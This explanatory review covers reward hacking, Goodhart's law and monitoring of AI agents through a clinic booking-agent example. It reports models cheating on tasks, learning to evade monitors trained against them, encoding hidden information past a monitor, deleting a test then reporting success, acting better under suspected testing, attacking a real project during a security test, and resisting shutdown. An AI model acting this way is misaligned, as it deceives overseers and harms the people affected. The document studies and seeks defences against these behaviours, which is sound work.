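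Turner has withdrawn one argument from the 2022 essay, which assumed that a system would form other aims before it learned anything about reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. The model that Anthropic trained on hackable tasks would be evidence about that prediction only if it faced Turner's choice between getting the reward and completing the task.

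The distinction between an agent that pursues reward and one that has merely learned a shortcut helps researchers who want to know why a model cheats. It would matter less to the clinic, because an agent that marks missed appointments as completed has judged badly in either case.

### The case for limiting optimisation

Maier and colleagues start from much the same premise as Turner, that a trained model need not satisfy its objective, but they reach a more pessimistic conclusion. A model trained to recognise insects may learn to rely on the leaves behind them and then fail when an insect appears on an unusual background.

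They combine this with the gap between a written objective and what its designer wants. Small gaps may do no harm at first. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies what happens under stronger selection, using a simple model in which the measured score is the true value plus an error:

M = G + ξ

Much depends on how often the error ξ is extreme. Suppose a supplier has 10,000 candidate booking agents, whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The supplier's test measures quality exactly, except that a bug adds 100 points to the scores of ten agents of average quality.

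| Agents the supplier keeps | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| All of them | 5.0 |
| Best-scoring half | 7.5 |
| Best-scoring 1% | 9.5 |
| Best-scoring 0.1% | 5.0 |

Stricter selection improves the agents until it keeps only the ten with the bug. If the bug also made agents worse, the last figure would fall below that of an agent picked at random. When errors are normally distributed, and so rarely extreme, the 2024 paper finds only a weak form of Goodhart's law. When extreme errors are more common, harder optimisation can do active harm.

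Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell beforehand which case applies, because measuring the error would require writing down the true goal. They also expect highly optimised agents to resist correction, since staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal. By the time anyone noticed the breaking point, it might be too late to go back. They therefore want to limit optimisation, either by stopping training early to leave a safety margin or by restricting how much a model can represent.

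The argument is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish where to put the limit. Nobody can know how much margin is enough without locating the breaking point. The results on Goodhart's law also cover only particular families of distributions, so Maier and colleagues can fairly call the harmful case plausible, but they haven't shown that it is the usual one. A limit can also do harm, because a clinic that stopped training its agent too early might end up with one that couldn't recognise an urgent case.

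When developers train a language model on human approval, they often already limit the optimisation mildly by subtracting a penalty that grows as the model's answers move away from those of the original model. Byrnes notes that this makes the model more useful, because it keeps the model from finding nonsense that happens to score well. Where a model's good habits come from human writing, limiting later optimisation may help to preserve them.

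Turner's hope is therefore compatible with Maier and colleagues' worry, because their shared premise allows a poor objective to produce good judgement and a good one to produce bad judgement. The premise doesn't imply how likely either outcome is, so estimating that requires evidence about particular kinds of training.

The odds may also change over time. *Two Notions of a Goal* notes that feedback stops shaping a system with a training cut-off once it is in use, whereas a continual learner keeps changing as it acts. If the supplier retrained the booking agent every month on the latest counts, each retraining would tend to weaken any concern for patients that lowered the count.

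### Does enough intelligence bring wisdom?

Judgement might need no special training if it were part of being intelligent, an idea Chang calls the intelligence-completeness thesis. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent agent would look far ahead, consider other people and avoid irreversible losses, because all of these affect its success at whatever it is trying to do.

The thesis is right about some effects. An agent that wanted a full appointment diary for ten years would have reason to keep its patients and earn the receptionists' trust. But it would have no such reason to avoid lengthening the queues in the hospital's emergency department if they never affected its diary, even if it were intelligent enough to predict them.

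Chang's main argument against the thesis is that intelligence involves accepting a goal, while wisdom involves asking whether anybody should pursue it. So optimising a system further for a fixed objective gives it no authority to question that objective. This argument is convincing for a system that treats one objective as final, but less so for a language model, which may question its instructions because it learned from the writing of people who question theirs.

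Chang also relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can serve any goal. If that is true, a brilliant system could have a terrible aim, so intelligence can't guarantee wisdom. But the thesis concerns only what is possible, so intelligence and decent aims might still usually develop together in systems that learn from human writing.

Some of Chang's examples can also be read as cases of prediction. In one, a patient with back pain keeps taking painkillers while the underlying injury gets worse, which Chang treats as intelligence without wisdom. But if the patient wants to stay healthy, a better forecast would be enough to change the decision, as the thesis predicts. Chang also cites Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens, to show that a wise arrangement can work without further thought, but somebody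 had to foresee the danger to make that arrangement.

Chang's remaining evidence is that models still flatter users, invent facts and use tools unsafely, even though they have become far more capable. Greater capability has not yet removed these faults, but we can't tell from this evidence how much it has reduced them, because developers changed their training methods at the same time.

Chang concedes that the boundary is blurred and that a system trained on human deliberation may reason in ways that look wise. But Chang worries that nothing guarantees it will reason the same way in unfamiliar conditions or under hostile pressure, and so wants a separate layer to govern objectives.

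### Knowing and doing

A model may also act against its own stated judgement. In July 2026, during a security test run by the UK AI Security Institute, one of Anthropic's Claude models attacked a real software project. The institute says that no harm resulted. When it later replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when researchers asked the model about such conduct separately, it often described attacking as harmful.

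The model could therefore often give the right verdict and still fail to meet Zhou and colleagues' definition, which depends on what a system does. Its separate answers show that having the relevant knowledge was not enough, though they don't prove that it reached the same verdict during the task. A clinic that only interviewed its agent about wound checks would learn little about how the agent would handle them when the diary was full. In the original test, the model ran with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

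Newer Claude models attacked less often, which suggests that developers can narrow the gap between knowing and doing. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may come partly from better judgement and partly from behaving well when they suspect a test. Comparing the runs in which a model voiced suspicion with those in which it didn't would help separate these effects, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

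## Monitoring several measures and reading the record

A model that behaves well when it suspects a test also needs a monitor, which is a person or program that watches its ordinary work and can raise an alarm. The clinic might track the share of patients who see their usual clinician, how long urgent cases wait and how often receptionists override the diary, while still training its booking agent on the weekly count alone. If the share of patients seeing their usual clinician falls from 70% to 55%, a manager investigates whether the agent is at fault or there is another cause, such as two doctors having been off sick.

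A measure used only for monitoring can be much cruder than one used as a reward. In optimisation, a better number counts as success, and the training algorithm changes the system to get one. An unusual number in monitoring is only a reason for somebody to investigate using other evidence, for example by reading the diary or talking to patients. The number of overrides would make a terrible reward, because an agent could reduce it by making the diary harder to override, but it is still a useful sign of trouble as long as nobody trains the agent to reduce it.

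### Putting the alarm into the reward

Once a monitor works, developers may want to train the system to avoid setting it off. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested this with a probe, which looks for signs of cheating in a model's internal activity, and with a second language model acting as a judge. Training penalised the models whenever they set off the monitor. The models consistently learned to cheat anyway, and to respond in ways that made the monitor less accurate. Those trained against the judge ended up only slightly better than before training, and those trained against probes ended up slightly worse.

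In simulations, less accurate monitors with random errors gave better results than more accurate monitors whose errors followed a pattern. An invented example shows why. Suppose the booking agent sometimes marks missed appointments as completed. A false entry earns 1 if the monitor misses it and −1 if the monitor catches it, and an honest entry earns 0. If a monitor misses 30% of false entries at random, each one earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training discourages them all. Another monitor catches 90% of false entries, but the 10% it misses are all of one kind. Entries of that kind always earn 1, so training makes them more common until the monitor catches almost no false entries.

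The alarms then stop, just as they would if the fault were gone. Keeping the monitor out of training avoids this, but it means the developer can't use the best available detector of a fault to train the fault away. The developer can still act on an alarm in other ways, such as fixing the task that rewarded cheating.

### Five axes and a moving baseline

Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, describes a monitor for AI agents called adaptive multi-dimensional monitoring, or AMDM. The motive was a lopsided literature. In a review of 84 papers that Shukla cites, 83% reported measures of capability, but only about 30% considered human-centred or economic ones. AMDM groups its measures, around 15 in the experiments, into five axes:

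| Axis | Possible measure at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Capability and efficiency | Bookings completed per hour |
| Robustness and adaptability | Success with garbled requests |
| Safety and ethics | Leaks of patients' details |
| Human-centred interaction | Patients' trust |
| Economic and sustainability impact | Cost per booking |

The first step puts the measures on a common scale:

z = (m − μ) / σ

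Here m is the latest reading, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of recent readings. If urgent patients have been waiting 20 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 4, a wait of 30 hours gives a z of 2.5. Because z measures how unusual a reading is, not how good or bad, nobody has to decide how many appointments a point of trust is worth. But AMDM then needs weights to combine the measures on each axis into a single score S.

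AMDM compares each axis score with a baseline θ that moves:

θ(t) = λS(t) + (1 − λ)θ(t − 1)

In Shukla's simulations λ is 0.25, so each new baseline is a quarter the latest score and three quarters the old baseline. An alarm sounds if the score is more than k standard deviations from the baseline. A simplified example applies this rule directly to the clinic's continuity, with a baseline of 70%, a constant standard deviation of 2 points, and k = 3, so an alarm needs a gap of more than 6 points. If continuity drops to 60%, the baseline moves to 67.5%, and the gap of 7.5 points sets off the alarm. If continuity is still 60% a week later, the baseline moves to 65.6%, the gap shrinks to 5.6 points, and the alarm stops.

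A further test looks at all the axes together, using a measure called the Mahalanobis distance. For two axes, it is

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

where x and y are the two scores' distances from their averages, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose efficiency and trust usually rise and fall together at the clinic, with a correlation of 0.8. In a week when both are 2 standard deviations above average, D² is 4.4. In a week when efficiency is 2 above and trust 2 below, D² is 40. With two axes, a false-alarm rate of about 1% puts the threshold at 9.2, so only the second week raises an alarm, although neither score was further from its average than in the first. Such an alarm calls in a person or starts an automatic response.

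Shukla compared AMDM with simpler monitors on simulated workflows in which agents drifted away from their goal, running each test ten times.

| Monitor | Average delay in detecting drift | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| Moving baselines only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Joint test only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| AMDM | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

If the rate applies to each reading, a monitor that takes a reading every minute would raise about 65 false alarms a day with fixed thresholds and 13 with AMDM. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how rare the problems are. A more sensitive setting produces more false alarms. When Shukla tuned each monitor to catch 95% of anomalies of all types, the false-alarm rate was 18.6% with fixed thresholds and 7.5% with AMDM.

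The direction of these results is plausible, but their size is uncertain. Shukla reports that AMDM detects anomalies 2.3 to 3.9 seconds sooner than fixed thresholds across anomaly types, but the reported delays imply a difference of 6.7 seconds for goal drift and 7.5 for safety violations. Shukla also collected two weeks of logs from a real workplace assistant and had two people label the anomalies, but the paper gives no separate results for those logs. Shukla acknowledges that the simulations simplify real deployments, that the five axes are not exhaustive and that their weights may reflect one organisation's values.

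A more serious weakness of a moving baseline, for the clinic, is that it adjusts to slow decline. Suppose continuity falls by half a percentage point every week. The baseline falls too, and the gap between them settles at 1.5 points, far short of the 6 needed for an alarm. Over a year, continuity falls from 70% to 44% without triggering one. Shukla reports that AMDM detects gradual drift well, but in simulations where delays last seconds. A fixed limit of 60% would trigger an alarm in week 21, so the clinic would need some fixed limits too. It would have to choose them carefully, because Shukla recommends calibrating the monitor during a quiet period of normal operation, and if continuity was already poor then, the monitor would treat poor continuity as normal.

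### Reading the whole record

Counts seldom show why something changed. A monitor can instead read an agent's full record, including its messages, its actions and any reasoning it wrote down. In the coding session where an agent deleted a test and then reported the tests as converted, its written reasoning mentioned the deletion. A monitor that only counted passing tests would not have flagged the session.

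Zhang, whose study of coding agents appeared in August 2026, built an automated reader for such records with colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. They defined overselling success as making overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work, such as declaring an incomplete task done, and monitor evasion as weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission.

For each behaviour, the researchers gave Claude Fable an informal description and annotated examples, which it expanded into detailed instructions for a language model acting as judge. The researchers reviewed these instructions and rewrote them where necessary. Each set contained a definition, a procedure for reaching a verdict and worked examples from sessions that people had checked. The judge then recorded whether the behaviour occurred, whether the verdict was a close call and whether the case was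 severe. A case was severe if it was flagrant (blatant and persistent, or showing malicious intent) or consequential (such as destructive action that would be hard to reverse). The researchers took particular care to avoid false positives among severe cases, which makes those cases more credible but may have led the judge to miss others.

| Source of sessions | Severe overselling | Severe monitor evasion |
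|---|---|---|
| Public collection, SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce's own coding | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The figure of about 2% therefore describes the public sessions, and the rate across the whole study was nearer 1%. The gap between the two sources is too large to be due to chance, but differences in users, tasks or models might explain it. The study also can't show which models behave best, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

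Sessions like these have an advantage over staged tests because an agent doing real work for a real user has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. But the judge reads one session at a time. At the clinic, it could catch the agent marking a missed appointment as completed and still find nothing wrong with any of the ten thousand bookings that together destroyed continuity. To detect that loss, somebody would need a count over months and would then have to read the bookings behind the count.

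### Assessors inside the laboratories

The company that runs a monitor often also sells the system being monitored. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. An outsider who can only test the finished model will struggle to find out, because the evidence is in the training records. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, adds in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests just before release come too late for some of the worst risks, which may arise while a company is already using the model internally.

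Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to such concerns in autumn 2026 by letting outside assessors work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know about its systems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six people have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic can't veto publication of their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls within them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR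 may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Their access varies with their task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them and whether the models' reasoning would reveal this. METR will check OpenAI's monitors as well as the model. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), it will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.

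OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including their unedited reasoning, and with selected internal evaluations. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. However, it may publish results only on released models, and OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information. An unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses.

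OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that assessors can't read the company's internal chat and need approval to talk to many employees, who could otherwise tell them what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

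Redaction has already caused a dispute. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal. A committee of the UK Parliament then asked for the full report. On 4 December, White (2026) declined on Anthropic's behalf, citing information that could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy. Outsiders now have METR's conclusions and a description of what is missing. They have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, but that is better than having to trust only Anthropic's.

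### Is an alarm threshold just another objective?

A sceptic might say that monitoring still relies on an explicit objective. Somebody at the clinic has chosen to measure continuity and set the limit at 60%. In effect, each week scores 1 if continuity stays at or above the limit and 0 if it falls below and triggers an alarm, and the managers want as many 1s as possible. Adaptive thresholds do not avoid the problem, because Shukla sets them from a false-alarm rate that somebody has to choose.

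The sceptic is right that a threshold contains a judgement about values, and that someone should have to defend it. Still, a limit that triggers a review works differently from a target. If the clinic maximises continuity, 75% is better than 70%, and the agent should give up something else to reach it. A limit of 60% gives no reason to prefer either. The two also differ below the limit. Suppose continuity falls to 52% because the clinic has taken on the 900 patients of the practice that closed. A target counts this as failure, whatever the reason. A limit brings in a manager, who may conclude that seeing the sick newcomers quickly was right and leave the agent alone. (Whether the manager can also suspend the agent's objective depends on how the clinic has divided control.)

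The difference disappears if alarms start to shape the agent. Penalising the agent for alarms during training does this directly. Keeping whichever version sets off the fewest alarms has a similar effect, because that version may just be the one whose faults the monitor misses.

Alarms can also affect training unintentionally. Suppose each review closes the diary for a day, so the clinic loses 40 appointments. The reward is still only the weekly count, but an agent that avoids reviews gets a higher count, so training favours behaviour that doesn't trigger the alarm. The clinic could reduce this pressure by adding the lost appointments back to the count when it calculates the reward.

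A limit can help even when the agent takes it into account while optimising. In Neth's example, maximising appointments alone gives a true utility of 4.25. Requiring the agent to keep continuity at 2 or above raises this to 6, not far below the best possible 6.64. But the agent will always reduce continuity to exactly the limit, and anything else the clinic values can still fall to its minimum if it has no limit of its own.

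People also respond to alarms. A manager whose bonus depends on a quiet month may not object to a proposed lower limit, or may approve every breach without reading the diary. AI developers face a similar problem when crossing a threshold would bring burdensome duties, because this gives them a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favour. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning ought to come while the risk is still low. A developer can most easily persuade itself at that stage that no warning is due, and a second reader of the evidence is most useful then.

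## Deciding when an objective should be set aside

An alarm prompts a manager to check the clinic's diary, but it doesn't determine who may suspend the agent's objective or on what grounds. Six proposals keep part of that judgement separate from the number the agent maximises.

| Proposal | Who judges | On what information | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward sound steps instead of results | A person, or a model trained to judge steps | Each step and the reasons for it | Somebody must divide the work into steps that make sense on their own |
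| Optimise one step at a time, guided by approval | An overseer | The action and its expected consequences, but not its actual ones | Good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise |
| Optimise until things get worse, then stop | The people in charge | Their overall sense of whether things are improving | Lost gains, and harm that shows up late |
| Work out which aims and constraints apply first | The system, under rules that people set | The request and its circumstances | Needless questions and refusals |
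| State the horizon, the people affected and the irreversible losses first | A governance layer that answers to people | The proposed objective and action | Delay, and the work of finding everyone affected |
| Return hard choices to people | Whoever has to make the choice | The options, once the system has compared them | People's time |

Only the first two come with experiments. The other four are arguments or designs.

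### Rewarding sound steps

In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued for supervising how an AI system works instead of what it achieves. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, although nobody had launched one before. Similarly, people could divide a long task into short steps that they understand, and train a system on each. This training wouldn't use a measure of results, so the system couldn't game one. It would help most with tasks such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, where results come too late to train on.

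At the clinic, one part of the agent might judge how urgent a request is and another might choose the slot. A nurse could assess the first part's judgements without waiting to see who ended up in hospital. But Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted there would be strong pressure to abandon this arrangement, because training all the parts together on one overall number almost always improves that number. If the supplier trained the agent this way on the weekly count, the part that judges urgency might learn to call complicated cases routine because that fills the diary, and its judgements would no longer reflect how urgent the requests are.

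Step rewards have since proved easier to game than their advocates hoped. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates rewards for verified final answers as the most resistant to gaming, while models can exploit step rewards by writing long but empty reasoning. Suppose the clinic gives the agent a point for each sensible question it asks a nurse and a point for a correct booking. The agent earns 2 points if it asks one question and books correctly, but 6 if it asks five. Each of the five questions may look sensible on its own, but the patient waits longer for the same booking.

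*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that, to avoid this, every action that maximises the expected total of step rewards must also lead to the best expected final outcome. Meeting this condition is desirable only if the clinic measures outcomes well. Otherwise, the step rewards would preserve the faults of the outcome measure. The survey's comparison also depends on having a correct answer to check against, and there is none for the policy forecasts that interested Stuhlmüller and Byun.

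Some researchers now avoid using a separate judge of steps. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) describes how they have the model finish the task many times from a given step and estimate the step's reward from the results. If seven of ten attempts succeed, its reward might be 0.7. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since a step that leads to success half the time would produce seven or more successes about one time in six. More attempts give a better estimate but take more computing. The method also makes a step's reward depend on outcomes again.

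### Approval in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that rewarding steps does not prevent gaming if training still adds the rewards up, because an early step can then earn credit for making a later reward easier to get. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but its foresight comes from the overseer and not from rewards that arrive later.

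For example, suppose an agent drafts the checklist on which the clinic will assess its week, and then runs the week. The overseer gives a thorough checklist 0.6 and an easy one 0.5. The week then scores 0.7 on the thorough checklist or 1.0 on the easy one. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.3 for the thorough checklist and 1.5 for the easy one, so it favours the easy one. The new method compares only the overseer's scores for the checklists, so it favours the thorough one. Even if the overseer missed the difference and gave both 0.6, the new method would not favour the easy checklist, so it can remove the reward for a trick that nobody has noticed.

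Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model now several generations old. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With the new method, which used the same scores, it received less reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten training runs of each method. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

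The second setting used invented loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged any. Changing only the nationality on an application greatly reduced the model's accuracy, which confirmed that the rewritten text still conveyed it. With the new method, the model scored about as well as it could using cash flow alone, and changing the nationality made no difference.

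In the third setting, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn twice the reward. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the first two rows below from the original researchers' released data and added the third.

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the intended task |
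|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| One step at a time, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| One step at a time, learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The perfect approval came from a policy already known to behave as intended, which no clinic would have. Farquhar and colleagues found that less accurate approval could still work on the grid if the agent optimised over somewhat more steps. Heath replaced perfect approval with the difference between the predictions of two simple models, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. The agent mostly failed at the task, so the absence of cheating is little evidence that this form of approval prevents it. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and longer training might have produced an agent that was competent or one that cheated.

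### What approval costs

The overseer must judge each action without waiting to see its result. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the copy's success served as approval of the agent's work. The agent learned to influence the copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank forms of approval by safety. In the safest form, the overseer asks whether an action would help her finish the job herself. In the least safe, she watches the real result and rewards whatever led to it, which is ordinary training again. Estimating step rewards from completed attempts is close to the least safe form.

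This makes the agent safer, but it also means the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. In a 2016 game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with their method. The agent can still do more than imitate an expert. They prove that if approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn from the next situation onwards, a perfectly trained agent earns at least as much as the expert. A booking agent could therefore do better than a good receptionist, though probably not by following a plan that would baffle her.

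Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems that existed when they published it, because developers could still detect and repair most gaming. They developed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow. The method does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as writing a program that just lists the expected test answers, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer.

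The clinic would also have to decide how large a step is. An overseer who judged one booking at a time might approve thousands that each do almost no harm but together destroy continuity. If she judged a whole month's proposed diary at once, she could see the pattern, but the agent could more easily hide something in the diary.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a remedy that requires no new training method, in which people build the best proxy they can, let the system optimise it, and stop if things start to get worse. They then look for a better proxy and begin again. In the earlier two-feature example, a clinic that started at (3, 3) and stopped at the right moment would keep a true utility of 6.58 instead of ending at 4.25.

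The rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, because things may get worse from the start. But following it is much easier for the managers than writing down everything they value. They only need to know whether the clinic is getting better or worse, though Neth concedes that even this is often hard to tell.

Slow harms make it hard to tell when to set an objective aside. Suppose each month of maximising the count brings 1 point of benefit at once and 3 points of harm six months later, when missed follow-ups turn into illness. The managers see the total rise to 6 points over the first six months. In the seventh month they gain another point, but the harm from the first month arrives and the total drops to 4, so they stop. The harm from the other six months then leaves the clinic 14 points below where it began. If they had optimised for one month and then waited six, they would have lost only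 2 points. A trial run therefore needs to be followed by a pause at least as long as the slowest harm they fear takes to appear, and they can plan that pause only if they know roughly how long that is.

Gradual harms are also easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. Suppose continuity falls by half a percentage point a week, while each week's figure also varies at random with a standard deviation of 2 points. A manager who compares each week with the last will see an apparent improvement about 43% of the time. If she compares it with the figure from 13 weeks earlier, she will see a decline about 99% of the time. The rule works much better with an old, fixed comparison than with a general sense of how things have been going lately, but that requires someone to have measured continuity at the earlier date.

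Neth raises two further difficulties. If things get worse for reasons unrelated to the system, such as a natural disaster, the managers might switch off an agent that was helping. An AI system might also prevent people from switching it off. Neth notes some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of it is role play. Neth thinks this problem is more tractable than constructing an ideal proxy for every situation.

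### Deciding first which aims apply

Stopping comes after at least some harm. Zhou and colleagues instead want a system to identify what is at stake before it acts. One stage of their proposal, context-to-objective routing, takes a description of the situation and returns the aims and constraints that apply, the people whose interests count, how sure the system needs to be, and when it must ask for confirmation or pass the matter on. The system then removes every action that breaks one of these constraints and chooses the best remaining action.

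For example, a man writes to the clinic to cancel all his mother's appointments. On helpfulness to him alone, cancelling might score 9, checking with his mother 6 and refusing 2. Because the mother's interests also count, the router should activate the constraint that nobody may cancel a patient's care without the patient's authority. That rules out cancelling and leaves checking with her as the highest-scoring action. If no permitted action were left, or the agent couldn't tell which constraints applied, it would ask, refuse or hand the case to a receptionist.

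A numerical objective can account for asking and refusing, because both are actions the system can choose. If the objective subtracts 1 point for the clinic staff time a question takes and 100 points for a wrongful cancellation, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%. The calculation is easy once somebody has supplied the two penalties and the probability, but it doesn't help if the agent has failed to notice that the mother matters.

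Mistakes by the router therefore do the most harm. If it classifies a dangerous request as routine, the constraints are never applied, and if it classifies a routine request as dangerous, the agent bothers patients and staff needlessly. Zhou and colleagues would add simpler protections for agents that can act in the world. The agent could show what a plan would do before carrying it out, prefer actions that staff can undo, and have access only to what the task requires. A clinic could adopt all of these without a reliable router. The router is still a proposal, since Zhou and colleagues offer neither a complete algorithm nor experimental results.

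### A layer that governs objectives

Edward Chang would put the check one level higher, on the objective itself. His governance layer, which has four components, would settle three things in advance: the time horizon, the people affected and the irreversible losses. The booking agent might, for example, propose deleting the records of everyone who hasn't made an appointment for two years, which would save on reminders.

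The first component, the Structural Utility Transform, rewrites the objective before the agent optimises it:

U′ = T(U; H, R, I)

Here U is the original objective, H the horizon, R the people affected and I the irreversible losses. The new objective U′ might count illnesses that appear years later, include patients who never call, and rule out losing a medical history. The second, the Moral Admissibility Interface, checks whether a legitimate authority has approved the action and whether the action deceives people, excludes those it affects or prevents them from contesting it later. An action can cause harm and still be admissible, as a surgeon's cut can.

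If these two components disagree, or the evidence is too thin, the Arbitration and Escalation Controller can revise the objective, refuse, pass the case to people or choose a reversible holding action, which here might be archiving the records. The Value Revision Channel lets people change the layer's rules through an authorised procedure, but blocks changes to some rules when the people seeking them are likely to be under pressure. For instance, the clinic could forbid a manager to relax a safety limit in a month when her bonus depends on it.

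The components exchange six assessments, which Chang calls coordinates.

| Coordinate | What it would ask about the records |
|---|---|
| Horizon adequacy | Does the plan count illness that appears after two years? |
| Relational coverage | Does it count patients who never contact the clinic? |
| Preservation against irreversible loss | Could staff restore a deleted history? |
| Moral admissibility | Has someone with proper authority approved it, and can patients object? |
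| Value revision and binding | Who may change these rules, and which must stay fixed? |
| Auditability | Can an inspector trace the decision without exposing records to outsiders? |

Chang keeps the six separate because a single total would let a good result on one offset a bad result on another. The layer may rank plans only after limits and vetoes have removed the unacceptable ones.

The agent would still maximise an objective, U′ instead of U. The layer adds a requirement that someone answer these questions before the agent starts. That would probably have saved the records, because asking whether staff could restore them suggests archiving them. It is less clear that software could answer the harder questions. Chang gives no formulas for the six coordinates, and the eight cases offered in support also shaped the framework, so they can't test it.

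### Returning hard choices to people

Ruth Chang would bring people in for a different reason, which is that some options are on a par. She would let machines make decisions, but design them to recognise such cases and leave them to people. Some technologists want machines only to inform human decisions. Chang thinks no government could enforce that rule worldwide and that it comes too late, since algorithms already choose the news people see and decide who gets a mortgage.

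This differs from the common design in which a system asks for help when it is uncertain. The booking agent might have exact forecasts of how many patients the clinic would see next year under each of two policies, and how many of them would see a familiar doctor. Under the common design it would not ask for help, because it would have no uncertainty to resolve. On Ruth Chang's view, it should still ask if the two possible years are on a par.

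The arrangement takes little effort for a policy that the clinic chooses once a year, but a lot for 200 bookings a week. It also adds little if the manager just chooses at random. It helps if she can commit the clinic to one kind of care, explain that choice to patients and keep to it the following year. But even a perfect detector of hard choices would miss cases where the objective gives a clear but wrong answer.

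### The regress objection

A defender of optimisation can reply to all six proposals that whatever judges an objective needs a standard of its own. If the judge is a model, somebody trained it to score well on something, and if it is a set of rules, its writers may have left something out. A judge of the judge would need a standard too, so the proposals seem only to move the problem.

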